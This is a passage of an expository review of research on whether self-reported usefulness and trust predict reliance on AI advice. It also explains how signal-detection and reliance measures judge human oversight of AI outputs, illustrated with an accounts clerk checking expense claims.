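The second experiment was smaller and more realistic. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, put 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulation suite with a patient mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, paper charts and an experimenter playing the nurse. The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses and treated six patients. They examined each patient and prescribed fluid and vasopressor, then saw an invented AI recommendation on a large screen and confirmed or changed their doses. Four of the recommendations were safe, and two were for dangerously high or low doses.

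Around each recommendation were four explanations:

- how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives
- how the AI expected the dose to change the patient's risk of death
- which five facts about the patient had mattered most
- which three past cases had most influenced the AI

Doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (an average of 962 fixations, compared with 704 when it was safe). Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received about 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, but the sample was too small to tell whether that difference was real.

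At the end, the doctors rated the usefulness of each of the four explanations from 0 to 4. No explanation's ratings correlated with how often the doctors had looked at it. The past cases had the lowest average rating, at 1.4, although doctors looked at them more than at any other explanation after adjusting for size on the screen. The past cases were also the wordiest explanation, and people look longer at text that takes longer to read, so a high fixation count may reflect effort rather than value. A doctor could also take in a simple chart at a glance and find it very useful.

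### Using an explanation to reject advice

Both experiments are consistent with the idea that ratings are poor evidence of influence, but neither tests it well. Adherence to the AI's advice doesn't measure the explanation's effect. A doctor might read a good explanation, see that the AI has misunderstood the patient and prescribe something else. That doctor has used the explanation as its designers should hope, but would count as having low adherence in the 2023 analysis.

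Suppose two doctors each receive ten good recommendations and ten bad ones. One ignores the explanations and follows five of the good recommendations and five of the bad. The other reads the explanations carefully and follows nine of the good and one of the bad. Both doctors have the same adherence, 10 out of 20. If the careful reader rates the explanations 5 and the other doctor rates them 1, the ratings correctly reflect who used the explanations but are unrelated to adherence.

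The 2023 experiment could not separate these cases, because there is no agreed right dose for such patients. It also had no first estimate from each doctor, so its measure of adherence could not distinguish a doctor who would have chosen the AI's dose anyway from one who had moved a long way to reach it. Explanations can also be useful without changing a dose, for instance by giving a doctor good reason to be confident in it.

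A fairer test would measure how much each doctor's adherence changed when an explanation appeared, separately for good and bad advice. Each doctor in the 2023 experiment saw AI recommendations both with and without explanations. But 12 prescriptions across four arms is only about three per arm, with different patients, which is too few to estimate the effect on one doctor.

The 2024 experiment by Nagendran and colleagues recorded doctors' estimates before they saw the AI's advice and labelled each recommendation as safe or unsafe, which solves part of the problem. It measured the AI's influence by weight of advice, which is how far doctors moved from their first estimate towards the recommendation. This had no strong link with how often doctors looked at the regions the researchers tracked. The explanations were identical for safe and unsafe advice about the same patient, so they could do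 little to show a doctor that a dose was dangerous. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether better explanations would have protected patients.

### How much a missing correlation rules out

A correlation of zero in a sample does not mean that the true correlation is zero. It leaves a range of plausible values, and the range depends mostly on how many people took part. For an observed correlation of zero among *n* people, the approximate 95% interval runs from minus to plus

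tanh(1.96 / √(*n* − 3))

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which converts the result back to the scale of a correlation. For 86 doctors the interval is ±0.21, and for 19 doctors it is ±0.45. Extra prescriptions from the same doctors don't narrow it much, because each doctor gave only one rating of a given explanation.

Even these intervals may make the studies look more conclusive than they are. When researchers write that two things did not correlate, they often mean that the correlation was not statistically significant. Among 86 people, a correlation of .20 would miss the usual threshold but be compatible with a true value of nearly .40.

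Unreliable measurements also shrink correlations. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people rather than noise, from 0 to 1. Charles Spearman worked out its effect in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose a single rating of usefulness has a reliability of 0.6, and adherence over three prescriptions has a reliability of 0.4. (These numbers are invented but not unusual for measures this short.) Measurement error would then shrink the correlation between them by a factor of √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49, so a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as about 0.24. A study of 86 doctors would miss a correlation of that size more than a third of the time, and a study of 19 would miss it about five times in six.

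In the larger experiment, ratings of the explanations were not a close guide to who followed the AI's advice. With the same reliabilities, a true correlation of .90 would appear as .44, and a test with 86 doctors would almost certainly have detected it. A moderate link remains possible. The 19 doctors in the simulation suite add very little evidence either way, because a test with so few doctors would detect even a true correlation of .90 only about half the time.

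### Reported trust and reliance

Larger samples do show a correlation, although for trust in the AI rather than the usefulness of its explanations. In the student experiment, Spillner and colleagues recruited 300 people online, and 298 finished. Each person judged the same 15 students from their grades, exams and family background. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others had to answer first. In each of these groups, about half also saw the three facts that best supported the prediction. Participants learned which answers were right only after they had filled in a questionnaire about trust.

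Reported trust correlated with the agreement rate at .25 (95% interval .14 to .35). Among people who answered first, it also correlated with the switch rate at .25 (95% interval .09 to .39). People who said they trusted the AI more relied on it more, but trust accounted for only about 6% of the variation. Both correlations are very close to the earlier figure of .26 between reported reliance and the use of explanations. A study of 86 people could easily miss a correlation of that size, and a study of 19 usually would.

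Spillner and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance are distinct because the two correlated at only .25, whereas two measures of the same thing should correlate at .50 or .70. They are probably right, but .25 exaggerates the gap because an agreement rate from 15 decisions is very noisy. If everyone had the same 73% chance of agreeing with the AI on each student, luck alone would spread their rates with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 12.5. Luck could therefore account for up to five-sixths of the variation in agreement, though less if some students were easier to judge than others. If luck accounted for two-thirds, Spearman's formula would raise the correlation from .25 to about .43, even if the trust questionnaire were perfectly reliable.

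Other results from the experiment also support the distinction and do not depend on that correlation. People who felt they knew less about the subject trusted the AI less but relied on it just as much. Explanations went with slightly higher trust among people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction (3.34 out of 5, compared with 3.20 without explanations) and slightly lower trust among those who saw it immediately (3.09 compared with 3.25). A team that tracked trust would have had reason to add explanations to the first version of the tool and remove them from the second, even though explanations had no reliable effect on how often people followed the AI in either.

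In the experiment, people who had to answer before seeing the AI's predictions accepted more of the wrong ones than people who saw them immediately. Earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues had found that answering first reduced over-reliance, so the effect may depend on the task. A manager who makes clerks type their own reading first, to measure their switch rate, may therefore change how much the clerks rely on the software.

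Another way to measure reliance is to let people delegate decisions. In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) trained 360 people to tell edible from poisonous mushrooms, using five examples with an AI's predictions and explanations. The participants then saw 20 new mushrooms without the AI's predictions. They could answer themselves or delegate the decision to the AI, and they found out at once whether the answer was right. Because delegating is a deliberate choice, this measure doesn't count people as relying on the AI when they merely reach the same answer on their own.

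People delegated only 35% of the decisions to the AI, although they were wrong on 45% of the mushrooms they judged themselves and the AI was wrong on about 20% of those it received. A right answer earned 15 points, and some participants lost 25 for a wrong one. At those error rates, those participants would have gained about 7 points per mushroom by delegating, but lost about 3 by deciding for themselves. Most people had been fairly satisfied with the explanations, and by the end they leaned towards saying they trusted the AI.

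Abbaspour Onari and colleagues conclude that the trust people report and the trust they demonstrate are fundamentally different. Much of their evidence compares averages, which can't show whether the people who reported more trust also delegated more. They did find a statistically significant link between delegation and later trust, but it explained only about 1% of the variation. Low delegation also doesn't necessarily mean distrust, since someone can trust the AI and still overrate their own skill at identifying mushrooms or prefer to decide for themselves.

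## Whether people can tell what influenced them

One possible reason why reported trust and actual reliance differ so much is that people don't know what affects their decisions. If so, the manager has grounds for ignoring the clerks' ratings of the strip altogether. The argument runs as follows:

1. People have little access to the mental processes that produce their judgements.
2. When someone asks about those processes, people answer with a plausible theory instead.
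3. A rating of an aid's usefulness is a report on such a process.
4. Ratings of usefulness therefore carry little information about whether the aid influenced anyone.

This would explain why the intensive-care doctors' ratings of explanations did not correlate with the doses they chose. But the evidence for the premises is mixed, and the premises apply to some questions much better than to others.

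### Plausible theories

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the classic case for the first two premises. In one experiment, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason for their choice, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson admit that some may have denied it to avoid looking silly.

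An older experiment in their review, by Norman Maier, is closer to an oversight aid. People had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier set a cord swinging as if by accident, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint afterwards, even under persistent questioning. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which helped nobody. All of them said that the twirling had helped and that the swinging cord had played no part.

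If people don't remember what influenced them, their answers must come from somewhere else. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that tested where the answers come from. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, and then said how much each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgments.

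The readers' reports correlated with the actual effects at .94 for intelligence, but at only −.31 to .14 for the other three ratings. The outsiders were about as accurate as the readers on every rating, and the two groups' answers correlated at .77 to .99. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups were using the same common-sense theories, which happened to be right about intelligence. They propose that a report should count as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

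That standard is useful to the manager. If people who have never used the strip would rate it the same way the clerks do, the manager learns nothing more from the clerks' ratings, even if they are correct.

The experiment is weaker than its correlations suggest. Each correlation covers only five details, so an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with true correlations from about −.88 to .88. The correlations also compare group averages, and because each woman read only one version of the file, nobody could work out how much the coffee had affected any particular reader. Nisbett and Wilson chose most of their test situations because they expected people to be wrong about them, so their results can't show how often people are wrong in general.

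### Stated and recovered weights

Other studies test individuals by comparing the weight people say they give to each piece of information, or cue, with the weight their decisions imply.

Suppose a clerk rates how suspicious each of eight expense claims looks, from 0 to 100. Each claim may have any of three warning signs: a low confidence score from the AI, a blurred receipt or a large amount. The eight claims cover every combination, so a manager can measure each sign's effect on the ratings by comparing the four claims that have it with the four that don't. Afterwards, the clerk divides 100 points among the signs according to how much they think each one affected their ratings.

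| Warning sign | Average rating with it | Average rating without it | Difference | Recovered weight | Stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence score | 44 | 20 | 24 | 60% | 20% |
| Blurred receipt | 38 | 26 | 12 | 30% | 30% |
| Large amount | 34 | 30 | 4 | 10% | 50% |

The differences add up to 40, and each sign's recovered weight is its share of that total. This clerk believes the amount mattered most, but the ratings mostly followed the confidence score.

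Real cases rarely come in such neat combinations, so researchers use regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each cue while holding the others constant. The resulting model describes a person's decisions but may not match the mental steps behind them. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) note that hundreds of studies have still found such models useful.

Nisbett and Wilson cite a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein of studies mostly involving clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. Every study that compared the weights people said they gave to different factors with the weights inferred from their decisions found serious discrepancies. Almost all of the studies also found some agreement, which Nisbett and Wilson thought impressive, but they suggest that the professionals were simply repeating rules from their training. To check this, a researcher could ask stockbrokers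 what weights a colleague uses and see whether those answers predict the stockbrokers' own decisions as well as their reports about themselves do.

The method may also make people look less self-aware than they are. Rakow (2014) points out in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that it compares two models, one the researcher infers from the judge's decisions and one the researcher elicits from the judge. Either model could be wrong. For example, a clerk who looks at the amount only when the receipt is blurred can't express that rule by dividing 100 points among the factors.

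Researchers can also ask people to recognise their own weights instead of stating them. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found that many people could pick their own policy out of a set that included other people's, which suggests that they know more than they can put into numbers. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports a more puzzling result. Its 32 British GPs were no better at identifying the prescribing policies they had stated themselves than the ones researchers had inferred from their decisions. Perhaps the doctors had worked out their stated policies on the spot, and so had no particular reason to recognise them later.

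### Recent evidence of self-knowledge

In newer experiments with better statistics, self-reports look more accurate. In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024), 239 people chose among three imaginary homes 14 times, with a new set each time. The homes differed in six features, such as size and commuting time. Participants then said what percentage of their decision each feature had accounted for, and repeated the whole task a day or two later with different homes. On average, the weights they stated correlated at .54 with the weights inferred from their choices.

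The recovered weights are supposed to be the objective ones, but they were less stable than the stated weights. They correlated at .47 between the two sessions, compared with .76 for the stated weights. Spearman's correction for unreliable measures would raise the correlation between stated and recovered weights from .54 to about .90. That is probably too high, because people's priorities may have changed between sessions, and the formula treats any change as noise. But people's choices also suggest that the two sets of weights agree closely. The weights people stated in the first session predicted 81.5% of their choices in the second, and the recovered weights predicted 83.6%. Random guessing would predict 33%. Cash and Oppenheimer used people's choices to work out which home sizes, commutes and so on they preferred, which made both predictions somewhat more accurate.

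The best evidence against Nisbett and Wilson comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants chose 100 times between two homes to rent or two films to watch, each described by nine attributes. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone weighs the attributes and adds them all together. Morris and colleagues also allowed for shortcuts, such as choosing by a single attribute, and found that only 40% of people weighed and added all the attributes.

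The correlation between the weights each person stated and the weights recovered from their choices averaged .80 and .86 in two experiments with homes, and .57 in one with films. About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages for homes were still .75 and .82 without those people. Morris and colleagues had also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average guess was .44.

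Morris and colleagues then applied a stricter version of Nisbett and Wilson's test. They showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them to work out the weights. The participants' own reports explained more of the variation in recovered weights than these observers' answers did, twice as much for homes and five times as much for films. So the participants knew something about their decisions that even well-informed observers didn't. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the participants might have relied on general knowledge of their own tastes and not observed how they made the decisions, but the difference hardly matters to someone who only wants accurate answers.

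The conditions were favourable, since the attributes were laid out in a table, little was at stake, and people were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. Results may be worse on less tidy tasks. In two studies of school choice, Cash (2021) found surprisingly low correlations between stated and recovered weights. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, individuals' accuracy ranged from near-perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about self-insight didn't predict who would be accurate. The manager therefore shouldn't trust a clerk's account more just because the clerk claims to know exactly how they decide.

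These experiments also differ from a rating of usefulness because they concern matters of taste, which have no right answers. A clerk might know exactly how much weight they gave the strip and still not know whether it made them more accurate.

### Asking at the right time

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accept most of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence but explain it differently. They argue that people can report whatever they are paying attention to, because it is in short-term memory, the small amount of information a person has in mind at any moment. People give their best reports when they think aloud during a task or answer specific questions immediately afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson agree that people know what they are paying attention to, and also what they feel and plan to do.

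Reports of this kind can be extremely accurate. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, people stated the rule they were following before they placed each card. Dulany and O'Connell reanalysed the results and found that the placement didn't match the stated rule on only 11 of 34,408 trials.

Ericsson and Simon's theory also predicts when reports will fail. People can't report something they never noticed, such as the position of a pair of stockings. They forget details after a delay, and when asked how they did a long series of tasks, they have to piece together a general answer. They also can't remember why they acted differently from someone in another group, because they never made that comparison at the time. Practice makes steps automatic, so an experienced clerk may be less able than a new one to describe how they read a receipt.

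This defence of verbal reports gives little support to ratings of usefulness. To answer "How much did the strip help you this month?", a clerk has to sum up hundreds of decisions from memory and compare them with a month without the strip, which never happened. Ericsson and Simon, like Nisbett and Wilson, would expect the clerk to guess. People are also prone to credit an aid by mistake, because it is easy to notice and looks like a plausible cause of a good decision.

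A more specific question avoids some of this problem. Ericsson and Simon give the example of asking people whether they solved a problem by breaking it into smaller goals. A bare "yes" is weak evidence, because anyone could say it without remembering anything. But if people immediately name particular goals that fit the other evidence of how they solved the problem, they are probably remembering them. Similarly, "the strip helped" is weak evidence for the manager. "I'd typed 80, then saw in the strip that the first digit was a 3" is much better evidence, and the manager can check part of it against the software's record of what the clerk typed.

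### What people say about wanting AI help

A recent experiment on AI writing assistants shows how much the timing can matter. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people saw pairs of imaginary work emails and chose which one they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. The 16 emails covered every combination of urgent or not, hard or easy to answer, important or less important sender, and routine or novel request. Each person made 15 choices and gave a reason for each, then ranked the four factors by importance and described how they had decided.

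Lai and colleagues used the 750 choices to estimate how strongly people wanted help with each email. In their model, if two emails have strengths *a* and *b*, the chance that someone picks the first is *a* / (*a* + *b*). Strength had a correlation of .60 with the effort of replying and about zero with urgency, yet people ranked urgency as the most important factor.

Lai and colleagues conclude that people's stated preferences mislead designers. They compared three simple rules for predicting people's choices. A rule that followed people's rankings was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for one that weighted all four factors equally and 61.3% for one that took its weights from the choices.

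These results are weaker evidence against people's self-reports than they seem. Urgency and effort had almost the same average rank (2.06 and 2.18), but the rule based on rankings gave urgency a weight of 40% and effort only 30%. The best rule's weights came from the same choices it was predicting, and even so it beat the rule based on rankings by just 27 choices out of 750. With only 16 emails, a correlation of zero for urgency is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -.50 to .50. Urgency could also have influenced different people in opposite directions, so that its effects cancelled out in the average.

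Of the reasons people gave right after each choice, 20.3% mentioned urgency. Another 14.7% mentioned that the reply would be complex and 12.8% that it was too simple to need AI, so effort came up more often than urgency. But in the accounts people wrote at the end, 66% mentioned urgency and 32% mentioned effort. The later accounts were longer, which could explain why they included more reasons of every kind, but not why the order reversed. People's immediate reasons were a better guide to their choices than their later summaries, as Ericsson and Simon would predict.

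Lai and colleagues suggest that people remember urgent emails because they are stressful, and that wanting help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort. The manager's clerks may similarly say they like the strip because it helps them catch mistakes, since that sounds more respectable than saying it saves them from straining to read receipts.

### Judging one's own accuracy

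People can also be poor at explaining their decisions but good at judging whether those decisions were right. This judgement is part of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Researchers can measure it by comparing people's confidence with their results, without relying on their accounts of what influenced them.

*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments on how AI explanations affect it. In one, 149 German estate agents predicted the asking prices of flats, and in the other, 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. For each case, they could make the prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI, and they got no feedback along the way. Before they started, some participants, chosen at random, saw three examples and charts of how the AI generally used each piece of information.

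The people who saw the charts became better at judging their own ability. They also delegated more often and got better at choosing which cases to delegate. These effects appeared mainly when the charts showed people that the AI's logic differed from their own, which made them less overconfident. For example, a loan officer might learn that the AI gives a lot of weight to whether an applicant is a new client, and start to doubt their own judgement of new clients. The charts did not change how people approached the predictions or how well they understood the AI.

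This is a benefit, but a usefulness rating could easily miss it, because people who have just become less sure of themselves may not feel helped. The earlier experiment on calibrated reliance showed that explanations don't always have this effect. One difference is that the charts came before the task and described the AI's general approach, so they didn't support a particular answer.

### Which questions survive

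The argument against self-reports is much stronger for questions about causes that people could not have observed than for questions about what they felt or noticed.

| Question for the clerk | What the clerk needs to know | Does the argument defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you like having the strip?" | A present feeling | No, but the answer is about liking, not influence |
| "What did you check on that claim?" (asked immediately) | What they were just attending to | No, though they may leave things out |
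| "What made you change that amount?" (asked immediately) | A reason they had in mind | Only where they didn't notice the real cause |
| "How much weight do you give the confidence score?" | Their own pattern of decisions | Partly, since accuracy varies widely between people and tasks |
| "How sure are you that this amount is right?" | Their chance of being correct | No, and the manager can check the answers |
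| "How much did the strip help you this month?" | How they would have done without it | Yes, unless they have worked both ways and seen their results |

Even in the last case, the clerks' average rating could be correct, because common-sense theories about what helps are sometimes right. To find out whether the clerks' experience adds anything, the manager could describe the strip to people in another department and ask them to predict how much it would help. If their predictions match the strip's measured effect on errors as closely as the clerks' ratings do, the clerks have learned nothing about its usefulness that an outsider couldn't guess.

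## What counts as catching more errors

The manager has to decide how to measure the strip's effect on errors before comparing it with anyone's predictions. An output is either right or wrong, and the overseer either accepts or flags it, so there are four possible results. Suppose an overseer checks 100 outputs without an aid and 100 equally difficult outputs with one, and 20 outputs in each set are wrong.

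| | Flagged, unaided | Accepted, unaided | Flagged, with aid | Accepted, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong outputs | 10 (hits) | 10 (misses) | 8 (hits) | 12 (misses) |
| 80 correct outputs | 8 (false alarms) | 72 | 5 (false alarms) | 75 |

Researchers calculate several measures from these counts:

| Measure | Unaided | With aid |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (share of wrong outputs flagged) | 10/20 = 50% | 8/20 = 40% |
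| False-alarm rate (share of correct outputs flagged) | 8/80 = 10% | 5/80 = 6.25% |
| Accuracy (share of all verdicts that are right) | 82/100 = 82% | 83/100 = 83% |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 10/82 = 12.2% | 12/87 = 13.8% |

A miss and a false alarm lower accuracy equally. With the aid, this reviewer has three fewer false alarms but two more misses, so accuracy rises even though 12 wrong outputs get through instead of 10. Accuracy can also be high without any checking, since a reviewer who accepted all 100 outputs unread would score 80%.

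### Discrimination and leaning

The measure d′ comes from signal detection theory. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. In this theory, outputs vary in how suspicious they look to the reviewer, who flags every output above some threshold of suspicion. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some correct outputs look more suspicious than some wrong ones.

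On this scale, d′ is the distance between the average wrong output and the average right one, in standard deviations. The leaning to accept or reject, or criterion *c*, is how far the threshold is from the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(10%) is about −1.28. Without the aid, the reviewer's d′ is 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28. With it, d′ is −0.25 − (−1.53), which is also 1.28. But *c*, which is higher when the reviewer has a stronger tendency to accept, rises from 0.64 to 0.89. The aid made the reviewer more willing to accept outputs but no better at judging them, and a note reading "this model is usually right" might have had the same effect.

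Two aids can also lead to the same accuracy even though people accept answers more readily with one than with the other. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people judged AI answers to hard exam problems, half of them wrong. People who saw the model's reasoning and people who saw arguments for and against the answer were both right 60.4% of the time. With the reasoning, people accepted 75.0% of the right answers and 54.0% of the wrong ones. With the two-sided arguments, they accepted 67.7% and 46.9%. According to the paper, only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But on d′, a measure of that ability calculated here from the acceptance rates, the groups scored 0.57 with the reasoning and 0.54 with the arguments, so they differed mainly in how readily they accepted answers.

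A tendency to reject can also do damage. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used five language models as overseers to check restaurant recommendations, and always showed them evidence that would expose a wrong one. When the recommendations came with a detailed account of the recommender's checks, the overseers' accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. They still caught practically every error, but their false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%.

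Chen and colleagues attribute the whole drop to leaning because d′ did not fall. Their reading is reasonable, but d′ is a poor guide when the hit rate is between 99% and 100%. z(100%) is infinite, so researchers must adjust extreme rates before calculating d′, and the result depends heavily on the adjustment. The formula also assumes that right and wrong outputs vary equally in how suspicious they look. If they don't, a change of threshold alone can change d′.

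You can't tell what caused a low d′ from the score alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between whether the cues to a problem are available and whether the overseer can notice them. If the photograph cuts off the bottom of a receipt, the clerk can't check the total however carefully they look.

### How common errors are and what they cost

If the reviewer's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same but the share of wrong outputs changes, the aid can look good or bad:

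| Share of outputs that are wrong | Accuracy, unaided | Accuracy, with aid | Accepted outputs that are wrong, unaided | Accepted outputs that are wrong, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.0% | 91.1% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| 50% | 70.0% | 66.9% | 35.7% | 39.0% |

The aid raises accuracy only while fewer than about 27% of outputs are wrong. This matters because researchers often make half of the AI's answers wrong, whereas a company would hardly keep a tool that bad. An aid could therefore lower accuracy in the experiment and raise it at work, without any change in what it does to the reviewer. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is the figure that customers of the process care about, but it mostly reflects how good the AI is. d′ is the same in every row. (Real reviewers may well change their threshold when errors become rare, which the table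 ignores.)

Whether the aid helps also depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. If they are equally harmful, the reviewer's mistakes add up to 18 units of harm without the aid and 17 with it. If a miss is five times as harmful, the totals are 58 without the aid and 65 with it. The aid is worth having only if a miss is less than 1.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. Chen and colleagues make the same calculation for their detailed accounts, which would be worth having only if a miss were at least about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

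The best threshold depends on the payoffs from all four results, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. If right verdicts cost nothing, the reviewer should flag an output when

(chance that a wrong output would look like this) / (chance that a right output would look like this) > (share right / share wrong) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

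In the example, with equal costs, the right-hand side is 4. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.28 who followed this rule would flag only about 7 of the 20 wrong outputs and 3 of the 80 right ones. This gives the highest accuracy the reviewer can reach, about 83%, but misses two thirds of the errors. If a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 0.8, and the reviewer should flag about 16 wrong outputs and 26 right ones, for a total cost of about 46 units compared with the original 58. The reviewer needs no aid to achieve this, so the manager might try telling the clerks to flag more before buying the strip.

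### Justified and unjustified reliance

None of these measures shows whether the AI changed anyone's mind. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer alone, see the AI's answer and then answer again. They count only the cases where the AI disagreed with the first answer and one of the two was right:

relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one / cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

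relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice / cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

These measures, unlike accuracy and d′, distinguish a clerk who made an error because of the software's advice from one who would have made it anyway. But each is easy to misread on its own. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. This means people followed only 30% of the right advice and 28% of the wrong advice, so they were reluctant to switch whether the advice was good or bad. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the 72% as a sign that people could largely recognise wrong advice.

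Someone who always ignores the AI scores 0% on AI reliance and 100% on self-reliance, and someone who always follows it scores the reverse. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, some researchers add the two scores. A sum of 100% means that the person can't tell good advice from bad, and only the amount above 100% is evidence of skill. In the hotel experiment, the sum was 101%, or 108% when the software highlighted the words that had influenced it.

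Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply d′ and *c* to the same kind of choice, using over 41,000 judgements from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos. When the AI disagreed, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. That is a d′ of about 0.4, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but they leaned strongly towards their own answers. (Berger and colleagues call it a "hit" when someone follows right advice, so a positive *c* in their paper means a leaning to reject the AI's answer. In the reviewer's example, it means the opposite.)

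That leaning led to more wrong answers because the AI was usually right when it disagreed with the person. In every 100 cases, they disagreed about 34 times, and the AI was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. At the rates above, people ended up right in 17 or 18 of the 34. If they had switched to the AI's answer every time, they would have been right in 21, even though they would have accepted all 13 of its wrong answers.

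Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI start with the same answer, because nobody can tell whom the person relied on. These include the most dangerous cases for an overseer, where the clerk and the software both read a 3 as an 8. Researchers disagree about how to score them. If both are wrong and the person keeps the answer, one scheme in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* classifies this as over-reliance, another classifies it as detrimental reliance, and Schemmer and colleagues' scheme doesn't count it.

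Results can also be poor when reliance is perfect. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell when the AI is right, and they use their own answer when it is wrong. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. With the AI, they reach 82% and 55%. Both rely on the AI perfectly, but Blake still gets 45% of the images wrong.

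Fok and Weld also object to grading each decision by how it turned out. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should follow the AI. Yet when the AI is wrong, this sensible choice counts as over-reliance under the usual definition. They suggest grading whether the person followed whichever was more likely to be right. This is fairer to the overseer but harder to measure, because it requires estimating those chances.

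### Beating both the person and the AI

A stricter standard is that the person and the AI together should do better than either does alone, which researchers call complementary performance, or synergy. Without it, a company that cared only about performance could drop one of the two. Schemmer and colleagues define reliance as appropriate only when the pair meets this standard, and their participants did not meet it, with or without explanations.

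Most pairs of a person and an AI don't outperform the better of the two working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (*g* = −0.23). However, *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that in the studies from 2022 and 2023, pairs did neither better nor worse overall than the better of the two.

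The newer *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI and shares almost no studies with the older analysis, yet its results are similar. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that could also be compared with the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18).

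Those 171 are under 9% of the total, and researchers who test the AI alone may study different tasks from those who don't. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Agreement with the 2024 analysis makes a serious mistake less likely. But both averages mix very different tasks and measures, including speed and creative quality, so neither predicts what would happen in the accounts department.

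In the 2024 analysis, the outcome depended largely on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the pair did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments gave people the same kind of help on different tasks. With bird photographs, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

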